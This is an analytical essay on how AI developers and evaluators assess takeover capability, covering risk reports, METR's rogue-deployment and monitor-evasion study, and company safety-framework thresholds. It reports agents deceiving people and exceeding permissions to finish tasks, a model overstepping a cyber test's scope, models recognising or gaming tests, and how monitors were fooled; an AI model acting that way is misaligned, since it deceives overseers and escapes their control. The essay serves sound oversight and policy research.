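Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* that people can fully observe loss of control only after it has happened, when it may be too late to reverse. Assessors therefore use proxies, measurable abilities that stand in for one they can't test directly.

Four proxies for takeover capability are common. The first is the ability to work autonomously for long periods, because a takeover would take many steps without human help. The second is situational awareness, which includes knowing whether one is in a test and what oversight exists, and which would help a system choose when to act. The third is sabotage ability, the skill of doing something harmful while appearing to do the assigned job. The fourth is ability at AI research, because a system that can build better AI systems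 might acquire whatever capabilities it lacks.

A high score for situational awareness casts doubt on the results of all the other tests, because a model that can recognise a test might behave better during it or deliberately do worse. In its August risk report, Anthropic lists as one of the main limitations the possibility that this awareness is more common than it believes.

Huang and colleagues tried to combine such measurements into one score. They used 29 tasks to measure 13 aspects of behaviour, grouped these into misaligned motive, harm-enabling capability and evasion of monitoring, and multiplied the three group scores. They compared the result with what 13 models did in 400 simulated cases, where a model failed if it completed a harmful objective without an AI monitor catching it. Across models, the correlation between the score and the average failure rate was 0.84. It fell to 0.57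 across individual models and scenarios.

The correlation suggests that the tests behind the score measure something real. But the simulations combine the same aspects as the score, and the monitor was GPT-4.1, a much older model than current ones, so the result shows only that these tests predict the results of other tests. The score also combines the chance that a model tries to take over with the chance that it succeeds. On a scale from 0 to 1, a model that scores 0.1 for motive and 0.8 for both capability and evasion gets 0.064, the same as a model that scores 0.4 on all three. The first model is much closer to a takeover-capability threshold, and a training mistake that worsened its aims could make it dangerous very quickly.

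### Arguments from inability

No test can show that a model could take over, so developers usually name something that a dangerous plan would require and present evidence that the model can't do it. A major advantage of this argument from inability is that it works even if the model's aims are bad.

A model's unreliability is more reassuring when a takeover plan has many steps that must all succeed. Suppose a plan has 50 steps and each must succeed on the first attempt. A model that succeeds at each step 95% of the time completes the plan about 8% of the time. At 99% per step, it completes the plan about 60% of the time. Real plans allow some retries, so actual models might do better. A plan with many steps also gives people many chances to catch the model, but a modest gain in reliability can remove most of the reassurance. Anthropic's August report includes a similar warning that relevant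 capabilities might change suddenly with scale.

Anthropic (2025) drew a similar distinction in its pilot risk report, where it took a model's limited ability as strong reassurance about harms that require long, reliable execution, but weaker reassurance about harms that a single action could cause. For example, a model that can't run a secret project for months might still insert one harmful line of code.

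In February 2026, Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 cited the model's limited reliability on complex tasks as evidence that it couldn't undermine the company's alignment tests, and rated the risk as very low but not negligible. In April, the *Alignment Risk Update* for Claude Mythos Preview looked at narrower abilities, including reasoning that humans can't read, keeping secrets, and acting carefully and decisively. It rated the risk as very low but higher than for earlier models, and by August the rating had risen to "low".

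The move to narrower abilities makes sense because a developer can no longer argue that models are generally incompetent once they can do long and difficult work. The developer has to argue instead that the models are bad at the specific things a secret plan would require.

### What Anthropic's August report concludes

The August report covers models that existed on 15 July 2026, including one that Anthropic calls Model 2. This model is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, and Anthropic uses it only internally. Anthropic does not plan to release it, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

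Anthropic considers eight ways in which a misaligned model might contribute to catastrophe. A model could deliberately do poor safety research, either in general or on particular projects. It could plant flaws in code or in the training data of later models. It could copy itself out of the company, run secretly inside it, or interfere with other developers or with governments. None of these is itself a takeover, but most are things a model could do now to make a later takeover easier. A model far below the takeover-capability threshold could therefore still pose a serious risk under Anthropic's analysis.

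Anthropic claims that its models lack strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately undermine Anthropic's oversight. This claim also supports its confidence in the models' aims. That confidence comes partly from not having seen severe misalignment, which is good evidence only if the models couldn't have hidden it. Anthropic acknowledges that if the models did have strong covert capabilities, many of its other claims would fail.

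In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a claim-by-claim critique, Mowshowitz thinks the models probably lack strong covert capabilities for now, but has doubts about the evidence. Most of it comes from evaluations, and a model with such capabilities might recognise that it is being evaluated. Mowshowitz also objects that ruling out eight listed pathways doesn't rule out the ones nobody thought of. Mowshowitz says the "low" rating seems right, mainly because the whole analysis is so uncertain.

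Anthropic's record of detecting incidents partly supports these doubts. Its first search for models that had reached real systems during security tests covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. A fourth, from January, came to light only in August, when staff were gathering transcripts to share with METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else of similar severity. The wider search suggests that such incidents are rare, but it is less reassuring about how quickly anyone would notice the next one, which would have to happen before a shutdown.

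In a separate incident, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Testers had deliberately allowed internet access, and the usual cybersecurity safeguards were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations. This is evidence about propensity: a model will sometimes overstep its limits while pursuing an assigned task, which makes it harder to rely on good behaviour. It is little evidence of whether the model could keep control of anything against people who were trying to stop it.

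### METR's test of rogue deployments

The closest published work to an assessment of takeover capability under existing countermeasures is a METR study of a much narrower question. METR asked whether agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. In February and March 2026, it examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, with access to non-public information about how the companies used them.

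According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the agents plausibly had the means and the motive to start a minimal rogue deployment, but they could not have hidden one of significant size from an active investigation, or kept it going against a company that made shutting it down a high priority. A system that can't survive its own developer's efforts to switch it off can't survive humanity's efforts either, so the models of early 2026 were well below the takeover-capability threshold, at least as those companies were using them.

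METR's evidence covers ability, aims and safeguards separately. Agents completed software projects that would take human experts days or weeks when progress was easy to check. They were significantly weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and predicting what an adversary would do. These weaknesses matter most to the argument that running many copies could make a takeover possible, because extra copies don't obviously fix them.

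METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish them or appear to have finished them. It knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious action to gain long-term power. The "motive" in METR's finding is therefore to get a task done, and an agent might start an unauthorised deployment for that reason without seeking power.

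To test safeguards, a METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving model. The researcher disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort, but the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also been reading the researcher's notes and brainstorming. Models at the time had to reason in readable text to do hard tasks, so METR concluded that they would find it very hard to beat the monitors. This conclusion would no longer hold if future models could plan well without writing down their reasoning.

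METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months, so its finding applies to the models of early 2026 and not to the later Mythos 5 and Model 2. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed Anthropic's August argument on METR's behalf, using only the company's own report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. Such a review can find gaps in an argument but can't replace the access METR had in the spring.

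### How fast the evidence is going out of date

Anthropic assesses automated AI R&D as a separate risk, but automated R&D also determines how long a finding that a model is incapable of takeover remains valid. In February, Anthropic rated the catastrophic risk from automated R&D as very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the company had not adequately supported that conclusion. Also in February, Anthropic (2026) conceded in its policy updates that ruling out that a model had reached its AI research threshold had become increasingly difficult and more subjective than it would like.

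The August rating was "low", but Anthropic was less confident in it than before. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) reports that Anthropic's best task-based tests had saturated, meaning models scored too close to the maximum for the tests to distinguish them. Mowshowitz reports that scores could still rise on one test, which measured how well models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers. Mythos 5 scored 50.3% and Model 2 scored 62.8%.

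METR then spent 11 weeks, from August to October, studying how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises the results. Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. This estimate ranges from 1.1× to 2.9× depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4× when models from other companies are included. METR tentatively attributed around 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance, and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

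The width of that range matters because Anthropic's policy sets an early-warning threshold for AI research, which the company described in April as AI doubling the rate of progress in overall capabilities. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Both can be true because a company can be improving its models much faster while none of its current models could do anything catastrophic. But faster progress leaves less time to act on the next assessment. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that publicly available models were also improving quickly at AI research and that their capabilities were becoming harder to measure.

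Outsiders have limited means of checking these assessments. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were significantly uncertain how to read it.

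## What developers' safety frameworks set limits on

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, the four companies whose internal models METR examined in early 2026, each publish a safety framework. The wording of a framework's thresholds determines when the company has to strengthen its protections. The 2026 frameworks contain 25 thresholds in total, none of which is the ability to defeat humanity. Sixteen concern help to human attackers, six concern what an AI system might do against its developers' wishes, and three concern the automation of research.

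The four frameworks are version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (in effect from July 2026), OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026), version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) and version 2 of Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* (April 2026). Anthropic still listed version 3.4 as current on 2 December.

OpenAI also has an older Preparedness Framework, which sets out its own approach to severe risks, while the governance framework explains how it meets its legal duties. The two overlap. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, from September, describes the Preparedness Framework's "Critical" cybersecurity threshold as the ability to discover new vulnerabilities in many well-defended systems and build working attacks on them without step-by-step human guidance. The governance framework's top cyber tier is almost the same. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety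 rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was already rewriting the Preparedness Framework in August. The count of 25 therefore includes only the governance framework.

### The thresholds, company by company

In the table, "help" means the danger is what people could do with the system. "Conduct" means the danger is what the system might do against the wishes of the people running it. "Proxy" marks an ability that is harmless in itself but could quickly lead to dangerous ones.

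| Company | Threshold | Phrased as |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Helping people with basic technical training make and use known chemical or biological weapons | Help |
| Anthropic | Replacing the scarce specialists needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons | Help |
| Anthropic | Misaligned systems in high-stakes settings, able to commit sabotage that raises the odds of a later global catastrophe | Conduct |
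| Anthropic | Automated research and development in key fields | Proxy |
| OpenAI | Cyber tier 2: removing the bottlenecks that stop small organisations from scaling up attacks | Help |
| OpenAI | Cyber tier 3: attacking well-defended systems without human intervention | Help (borderline) |
| OpenAI | Weapons tier 2: helping novices create known biological or chemical threats | Help |
| OpenAI | Weapons tier 3: helping experts create new threats, or completing the work without people | Help (borderline) |
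| OpenAI | Loss-of-control tier 2: expert-level work and reliable evasion of detection | Conduct |
| OpenAI | Loss-of-control tier 3: better than top experts, with evasion that monitoring can't rule out | Conduct |
| Google | Weapons uplift causing severe harm | Help |
| Google | Weapons uplift causing significant but not severe harm | Help |
| Google | Cyber uplift causing severe harm | Help |
| Google | Harmful manipulation (exploratory) | Help (borderline) |
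| Google | Stealth and situational awareness | Conduct |
| Google | Acceleration of machine-learning research | Proxy |
| Google | Full automation of machine-learning research | Proxy |
| Meta | Cyber 1: much cheaper or easier attacks on typically defended targets | Help |
| Meta | Cyber 2: automated discovery and exploitation of critical flaws in popular software | Help (borderline) |
| Meta | Cyber 3: fraud, extortion and scams on a large scale | Help |
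| Meta | Chemical and biological 1: known medium-impact weapons for less skilled attackers | Help |
| Meta | Chemical and biological 2: high-impact weapons, equivalent to known ones, for skilled attackers | Help |
| Meta | Chemical and biological 3: new high-impact biological weapons for skilled attackers | Help |
| Meta | Loss of control 1: people can no longer evaluate a system's safety before deployment | Conduct (borderline) |
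| Meta | Loss of control 2: people can no longer monitor a system in operation | Conduct |

The table omits the lowest tier in each of OpenAI's three series because those tiers describe ordinary abilities, such as giving attackers no more help than public sources do. Including them would raise the total to 28, with 18 about help, and leave the share about help at 64%.

The four borderline entries under "help" describe things a system could do with little or no human involvement. OpenAI, Google and Meta treat them as misuse because they expect a person to choose the goal. Without these four entries, help would still be the largest class, with 12 of the 25. Meta's borderline entry under "conduct" covers both AI research that moves too fast for the company's tests and models that behave differently when tested.

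The number of thresholds is weak evidence of how seriously each company takes each danger. Meta lists three cyberattack outcomes separately, while Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold, even though its public models block risky cybersecurity work. Anthropic says the policy covers only the catastrophic risks it prioritises most and that its usage rules address others.

The proxies are few, but some of the strictest protections depend on them. For each of its more serious capability levels, Google recommends how securely developers should guard a model's weights, using a scale from the research organisation RAND. It recommends slightly more than level 2 for weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation, level 3 for models that have sped up AI research, and level 4 for models that could automate it. Google's reason for level 4 is that thieves with enough computing power could use such a model to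 quickly reach far more dangerous capabilities.

### Different wording for similar misuse

The companies mostly agree on which weapons worry them, but they describe the amount of help a model might give in ways that are hard to compare. Anthropic asks whether a model can "significantly help" people with a background such as an undergraduate science degree. OpenAI asks whether a model can give "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to people with basic relevant training, and Meta asks whether a model would "substantially contribute" to a scenario in which small groups succeed at complex laboratory work.

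Google's wording is the closest to a calculation of expected harm. Its weapons level applies when uplift to attackers with low to medium resources would result in additional expected harm "at severe scale". Expected harm depends on the number of attempts and the damage from each success, so a large uplift to an attack that almost nobody tries might not count. But Google gives no figure for "severe", or for the "significant" harm at its lower level.

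Anthropic gives the most detail in its threshold for new weapons. The attackers are a team with millions of dollars and support from people with recent PhDs from top programmes. The model must be able to replace a kind of specialist of whom there are perhaps hundreds worldwide, and the weapon must be capable of harm comparable to COVID-19 or worse. The baseline is a world in which the best AI models are those of 2023. These details let an outsider see what Anthropic would have to believe before declaring the threshold crossed, although the capability is still not easy to test.

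Google measures uplift against a world without generative AI. Meta uses two baselines in one document. Its framework covers only outcomes that would be impossible using existing tools other than general-purpose AI, but it defines an uplift study as a comparison with people who have textbooks, the internet and existing AI models. A new model that is only slightly better than its predecessors could show a large uplift against the baseline without AI and almost none against the one that includes existing models.

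Meta also changed what it takes to cross a threshold. Under its 2025 version, the main test was whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, meaning that the model was essential to it. The main test is now whether the model would be a material factor. This much lower bar is better, because a model could be very helpful to a determined attacker and still fall below the old threshold if the attacker had a slow alternative route. At the same time, Meta softened the response. For critical risk, "Stop" became "Develop with Mitigations", and for high risk, "Do not release" became "Deploy with mitigations".

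### Thresholds for an AI system's own conduct

Anthropic's threshold for misaligned systems covers AI that people rely on heavily, that has extensive access to sensitive assets, and that has a moderate capacity for independent action and subterfuge. Together, these conditions must make it plausible that the AI could commit sabotage that irreversibly makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. Anthropic thinks this currently concerns mostly systems at AI companies, where they might interfere with their successors' training or with the evidence about their safety.

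Anthropic calls its thresholds "capability or usage" thresholds. Usage matters a great deal for this one because a company could cross it by giving an existing model more access, without any new training. So testing the model in isolation isn't enough to determine whether the company has crossed it.

Anthropic also makes different promises about misaligned systems than about weapons. It promises to maintain or improve its existing classifiers, access controls and other protections against known weapons. For misaligned systems, it promises regular reports on its models' capabilities and propensities, its monitoring and the overall risk. It recommends that every leading developer make a strong argument that its systems will not commit such sabotage, and it expects to meet this standard itself but does not guarantee that it will. At first, the argument can rest largely on the systems' limited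 abilities, but as those limits disappear, it needs evidence about monitoring and propensities.

Google has a single, low level for model conduct. A model reaches it when it has enough stealth (the ability to get around basic oversight) and situational awareness that, without additional safeguards, Google "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". Google classes this as a "tracked" level, which it uses for significant but not severe harm. It has no separate level for severe harm from misalignment, which it covers through its two levels for machine-learning research.

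Google's safeguards against misuse apply when it releases a model outside the company. Its safeguards for stealth and automated research also apply to risky internal uses, such as having a model build security infrastructure, because a misaligned model could do serious harm before its release.

OpenAI describes dangerous conduct in the most detail, but calls its loss-of-control tiers exploratory, except for risks related to AI self-improvement. At tier 2, a model does sustained work about as well as an expert and can reliably evade several kinds of detection, including monitors that read its written reasoning. That would remove one of the main reasons for reassurance in METR's assessment, which relied on models having to reason in readable text. At tier 3, a model outperforms leading experts on most complex projects and works independently for long periods, and monitoring can no longer reliably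 rule out that it is evading human control.

Meta instead sets its limits at the failure of safeguards. It argues that many paths to catastrophe involve the same few failures, whereas nobody can list all the harms that might follow. It therefore tests for abilities that would defeat evaluation or monitoring, such as recognising a test and changing behaviour to pass it, or disabling a monitor. Meta can measure these abilities now. But it openly states that its approach assumes catastrophic harm would eventually follow if a system stopped performing as intended.

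Anthropic has largely dropped an earlier kind of conduct threshold from its policy. The first version, in 2023, had a threshold for autonomous replication and adaptation, roughly a model's ability to copy itself and keep running without human help. In October 2024 Anthropic turned this into a checkpoint that would prompt more testing and preparation but would not automatically require stronger safeguards. It said it had set the original threshold while still working out the threats, and that replication at the level it first had in mind did not call for the stricter standard. The same revision added a threshold for AI research. The change to the replication threshold is notable because self-copying is an obvious step in many takeover stories, but Anthropic had a reasonable case, since a system that can copy itself may still be easy to find and switch off.

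### Automated research as a proxy

A model could cross the threshold for automated AI R&D without being able to make a weapon or fool a monitor. Anthropic includes this threshold because faster AI research could make all the other threats in its policy develop very quickly. The threshold formally covers other fields, such as energy, robotics and weapons development, but for now Anthropic tests only AI research.

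Either of two developments would meet the threshold. Anthropic's models could become able to replace all its research scientists and engineers, at a cost within a factor of five of theirs. Or AI progress could accelerate dramatically, meaning that Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and twice the fastest sustained rate it saw before AI contributed much. Automation must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to further acceleration.

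Progress compounds, so doubling its rate squares the yearly gain. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, so effective compute (training computation adjusted for better algorithms) grows ninefold. At double the rate, two years of progress happen in one, and effective compute grows 81-fold (9 × 9). Doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily double the rate of progress, because research also depends on other inputs.

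In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that the threshold is not met if AI only keeps progress from slowing. Suppose that the yearly gain would have fallen from ninefold to threefold without AI tools (the slowdown figures are invented), but the tools keep it at ninefold. AI has then doubled the rate of progress, since a ninefold gain equals two successive threefold gains, but the threshold is not met because progress is no faster than before. Anthropic reasons that such a trend might simply continue, whereas the threshold is meant to detect the start of a runaway process. This makes sense for predicting capabilities but is less helpful for judging opportunities for sabotage, because AI systems could be doing much of a company's research while overall progress stays steady.

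Google's acceleration level applies once a model "has been used" to accelerate AI development substantially beyond historical rates. Read literally, it applies only after the acceleration has happened, although Google's separate alert thresholds are supposed to give advance notice. Anthropic can count acceleration that it only expects. Google's automation level requires a model that can do the work of "any team" of Google researchers focused on improving AI capabilities. "Any team" could mean at least one team or every team, and models might meet the first standard years before the second.

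This threshold has greater consequences at Anthropic than any other. A model that crosses it counts as "highly capable" under the policy, and if Anthropic publishes a risk report on such models with significant redactions, it must obtain an outside review of the report. Anthropic also promises to delay under certain conditions, which it does not do for either weapons threshold. If it has or will soon have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will hold back development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.

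### What comes nearest to takeover

None of the four companies has written a takeover-capability threshold, though each has written something that resembles part of one.

Anthropic's threshold for misaligned systems is the closest in structure to a takeover-capability threshold. It concerns what systems could plausibly do "if directed toward this goal", whether or not they have bad aims, and the danger is global catastrophe. But to cross it, systems need only be able to make a later catastrophe substantially more likely. A model that secretly corrupted its successor's safety tests could be past this threshold even if it had no way to take power itself. Anthropic's limit is therefore well below takeover capability, which is sensible for a company that wants time to respond.

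OpenAI's tier 3 comes closest to describing the necessary abilities. Its examples include carrying out detailed plans without detection and acquiring resources "against active countermeasures". But OpenAI doesn't specify the scale. A system that no government could stop would fit the description, but so might one that kept control of a few rented servers while a security team tried to remove it.

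Meta comes closest to describing a takeover in its definition of loss of control, which applies only when people have no feasible way to regain control of AI systems that could significantly affect the world. Its thresholds come much earlier, when people can no longer test or monitor a system. Meta has not yet set limits on some of the abilities that would matter most in a takeover. It says more research is needed before it can set limits on systems that copy their own weights out of the company, gather money and computing power, and replicate, or on AI control of drones, robots and power grids.

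At the end of November 2026, OpenAI's leaders endorsed an idea closer to a takeover limit. In *People must remain in control of the future*, they call for limits "on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". Such a limit would compare the strength of AI systems with that of humanity, as a takeover-capability threshold does. But the proposal is for shared standards and doesn't add a threshold to either of OpenAI's frameworks.

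The existing conduct thresholds are best understood as early warnings. A company that tests often enough should find that it has crossed them well before its systems could take over. Their weakness is that once a company has crossed them all, no further threshold marks the point at which takeover becomes possible, so the company would have to recognise that point from its general assessment of risk.

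### How law shapes the texts

Company frameworks came before the laws that now govern them. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes the frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. The laws now influence the frameworks too, most visibly at OpenAI, which wrote its governance framework to satisfy SB 53 and the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice.

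SB 53 ties catastrophic risk to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. OpenAI uses the same figures in its definition of systemic risk. The EU Code has four main categories of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. OpenAI's framework has a section on each, but it sets no tiers for manipulation and says that monitoring a model after release is often a better response than testing it beforehand. OpenAI may well include manipulation mainly because the Code requires it.

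Both SB 53 and the Code include loss of control, but an incident can meet the legal definition without being close to a takeover. OpenAI's definition includes a model evading the controls of its developer or user, and autonomous conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. An AI agent that stole $1 billion from a bank on its own initiative would qualify, even if staff switched it off the same afternoon. But a gradual transfer of power to AI systems might involve no single incident that reaches the figures. OpenAI's definition could still cover such cases, because it presents the figures as one example of severe harm.

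Anthropic keeps the legal definition of "catastrophic risk" out of its main policy and deals with SB 53 in a separate document. In the main policy, it uses the term in what it calls the plain meaning, with existential threats and the fundamental destabilisation of global systems as examples. Its threshold for new weapons involves harm at least on the scale of COVID-19, which killed millions of people, or at least tens of thousands of times more than the 50 deaths in the legal definition. When two companies each report that a model poses little catastrophic risk, they may therefore be ruling out very different events.

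### How precisely the thresholds are defined

Even Anthropic's threshold for AI research, the most carefully worded, has been hard to apply. METR thought the company's July models might already have crossed it. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes a 10 November filing in which Anthropic determined that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A day earlier, Anthropic had written in its system card for Mythos 5.2 that this model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one is about the company's direction and the other about a single model. But a threshold that allows both answers in the same week is a poor trigger for automatic action.

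Anthropic has revised this definition repeatedly. It split the threshold into two levels in March 2025, clarified the meaning of "doubling" in April 2026, and revised the definition again in July, conceding that it "has proven difficult to operationalize". The company also revised its definition of new weapons in May 2026, so the problem extends beyond research.

Anthropic has also moved away from deciding in advance what each threshold requires. GovAI notes that the first version of Anthropic's policy set out the protections for each capability level and committed the company to pausing if it couldn't put them in place in time. Anthropic now says it can't specify in much detail which tests will show that a threshold has been passed, and asks developers for strong arguments instead. There is a good case for this flexibility, because tests go out of date quickly. But Anthropic warns that developers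 may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment, and recommends that third parties eventually judge the arguments.

Meta has gone furthest in the other direction by publishing numbers. In cybersecurity, a model stays at the lowest risk rating if it scores below 75% in every category of a set of simple hacking puzzles, with ten attempts at each puzzle. That is stricter than it sounds. If attempts are independent, a model with a 13% chance of solving a puzzle on any one attempt has a 75% chance of solving it at least once in ten:

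1 − (1 − 0.13)^10 ≈ 0.75

A model that fails most of the time can therefore trigger further testing, which is appropriate when an attacker can simply try again.

Meta's numbers for loss of control are less convincing. One checkpoint is whether a model can consistently complete software tasks that take a professional two hours or more. METR found agents completing projects that would take experts days or weeks, so the leading models of 2026 should pass this checkpoint easily, and the outcome then depends on the harder tests that follow. For those tests, Meta often uses phrases such as "high consistency" without giving a figure. It does give illustrative limits for propensity, such as a score of at most 50% on a test of misaligned behaviour by AI agents. Although anyone can check whether a model meets that limit, it is hard to see why a model that misbehaved in almost half of such tests should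 be acceptable. Meta says that it may revise the figures as its methods improve.

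## Why most thresholds concern misuse

Companies say they set limits on dangers that they can measure and that they have good threat models for, meaning step-by-step accounts of how the harm would happen. Outsiders also suspect other motives, such as a preference for limits that don't hurt sales. The companies' stated reasons have the best support, because they also explain which misuse risks the companies leave out.

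Most companies set limits on capability, although a limit on risk would be closer to what they care about. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) calls capability thresholds an effective compromise because capabilities are easier to measure than risk. Aviation regulators can set a maximum probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour because they have accident data and understand how aircraft fail, but the forum thinks such estimates are too difficult for AI at present. It also describes weapons and advanced cyberattacks as typical subjects of safety frameworks.

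### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets five criteria for choosing which capabilities to track. If a capability's risk meets them, OpenAI tests its major new models for that capability and prepares safeguards in advance. The table applies the criteria to a biological-weapons capability, which OpenAI tracks, and to takeover capability. The last column is an inference, because OpenAI itself doesn't apply the criteria to takeover.

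| Criterion | What OpenAI requires | Biological weapons | Takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | An identifiable causal path to severe harm | Pass | Disputed |
| Measurable | Tests of capabilities that closely track the potential for that harm | Pass, with much uncertainty | Fail |
| Severe | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Pass | Pass |
| Net new | An outcome that existing tools, such as those of 2021, could not produce at that scale, for that attacker or at that cost | Pass | Pass |
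| Instantaneous or irremediable | Harm that people feel immediately or have no feasible way to remedy | Pass | Pass |

Takeover meets the criteria of severity, novelty and irreversibility at least as well as biological weapons do. States have made biological weapons without AI, so OpenAI can count a biological capability as new only by considering who the attackers are and what an attack costs them. Nobody could have taken over from humanity with the tools available in 2021. Takeover is also permanent by definition, whereas people can contain some outbreaks.

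Plausibility is harder to judge. OpenAI divides the creation of a biological threat into five stages and tests each one. Karnofsky's account of takeover may be enough if OpenAI requires only a path someone can describe, but it isn't enough if the path must be as detailed as the one for biology.

Researchers clearly lack an adequate way to measure takeover risk. In misuse-uplift trials, they at least observe some of the steps an attacker would need. They can also test an AI system's stealth or autonomy, but without a record of takeover attempts, they can't tell how much a higher score raises the chance of a successful takeover.

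This criterion fits OpenAI's broader approach to safety. *How we think about safety and alignment* says the company learns from releasing models step by step "rather than just theoretical principles". This works reasonably well for misuse, because a company can watch people try to misuse a model and then tighten its safeguards, but it works badly for takeover, because nobody could apply the lessons of a successful attempt.

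### What OpenAI kept and dropped

The 2025 framework helps test the different explanations because OpenAI moved several risks at once. If the company simply preferred to set limits on misuse, we would expect it to have kept the misuse risks and dropped the others.

OpenAI stopped tracking nuclear and radiological weapons and made them a "research category", for risks that don't yet meet the five criteria. These weapons are an obvious misuse risk, and governments have studied them for decades. But OpenAI said it couldn't fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting, and pointed to physical barriers such as access to fissile material.

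OpenAI also continued to track AI self-improvement. Its main worry here is that research could speed up so much that its oversight can't keep pace, which might threaten human control of the AI system itself, rather than that people will misuse the system. The lower threshold for this danger also uses a human baseline. A model reaches it if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024.

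OpenAI had previously grouped self-improvement with acting autonomously for long periods and replicating without human help. It turned the other two into separate research categories, saying that their threat models were not yet mature enough. All of these decisions fit the explanation based on measurement and threat models better than a simple preference for focusing on misuse.

Persuasion fits less neatly. OpenAI removed it from the framework, saying that it didn't meet the criteria and that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz could find only one criterion that might exclude it, the requirement that harm be instantaneous or irremediable, and objected that people might be unable to reverse the harm from a very persuasive AI because it would have persuaded them not to. A gradual takeover could present the same difficulty,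 since each step might look reversible to people who no longer wanted to reverse it.

A company could write criteria to justify decisions it had already made, but Anthropic had given a similar reason in 2024 for downgrading its own replication threshold.

### Did companies expect misuse first?

Another explanation is that companies expected dangerous misuse to arrive before dangerous autonomy. Anthropic wrote its first safety levels in detail and left the higher ones largely undefined, because it was hard to specify safeguards for models several generations away. The level it activated in May 2025 mainly concerned chemical and biological weapons. In September 2026, OpenAI rated its model Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the first model it had rated that way. No company has reported a model that could take over, so the expected order has held so far.

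This explains why the misuse thresholds are more detailed, but it is a weaker explanation for the absence of a takeover threshold. Frameworks are meant to prepare for abilities that models don't yet have. The early ones included limits on autonomy, even though Anthropic describes the models of September 2023 as essentially chat interfaces. If companies had left out dangers mainly because they were distant, they would have left out autonomy at first and added it as agents improved. Instead, they included it early and later downgraded it.

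### Safeguards, motives, law and sales

Companies also know more about preventing misuse than about guarding against a misaligned model. Anthropic says it introduced its ASL-3 protections at reasonable cost. For a misaligned model, OpenAI's framework suggests arguing, for example, that the model lacks autonomy, follows instructions reliably, or can't escape oversight. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls the directions for misuse safeguards "fine" and some of those for misalignment "quite worrying". It finds it unclear in both cases how much assurance would be enough.

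A known safeguard makes a threshold easier to adopt, but a company can set a threshold before it knows how to make models that cross it safe. For example, OpenAI's highest thresholds for biology, cybersecurity and self-improvement all require the company to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

Disagreement about what AI systems want may also help explain why most thresholds concern misuse. A takeover-capability threshold doesn't depend on what AI systems want, but a company will only spend money on preventing takeover if it thinks they might attempt one, and people disagree about that far more than about whether terrorists exist. Google avoided this dispute in February 2025 by setting thresholds for AI systems that might undermine human control without saying how likely they were to do so.

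A company can still write thresholds for an AI system's conduct despite the dispute, but the dispute can make them harder to test. Two of OpenAI's research categories, deliberately underperforming on tests and undermining safeguards, cover both whether a model can do these things and how likely it is to do them. For biology, OpenAI only needs to find out what the model can do, and it can test a version that almost never refuses.

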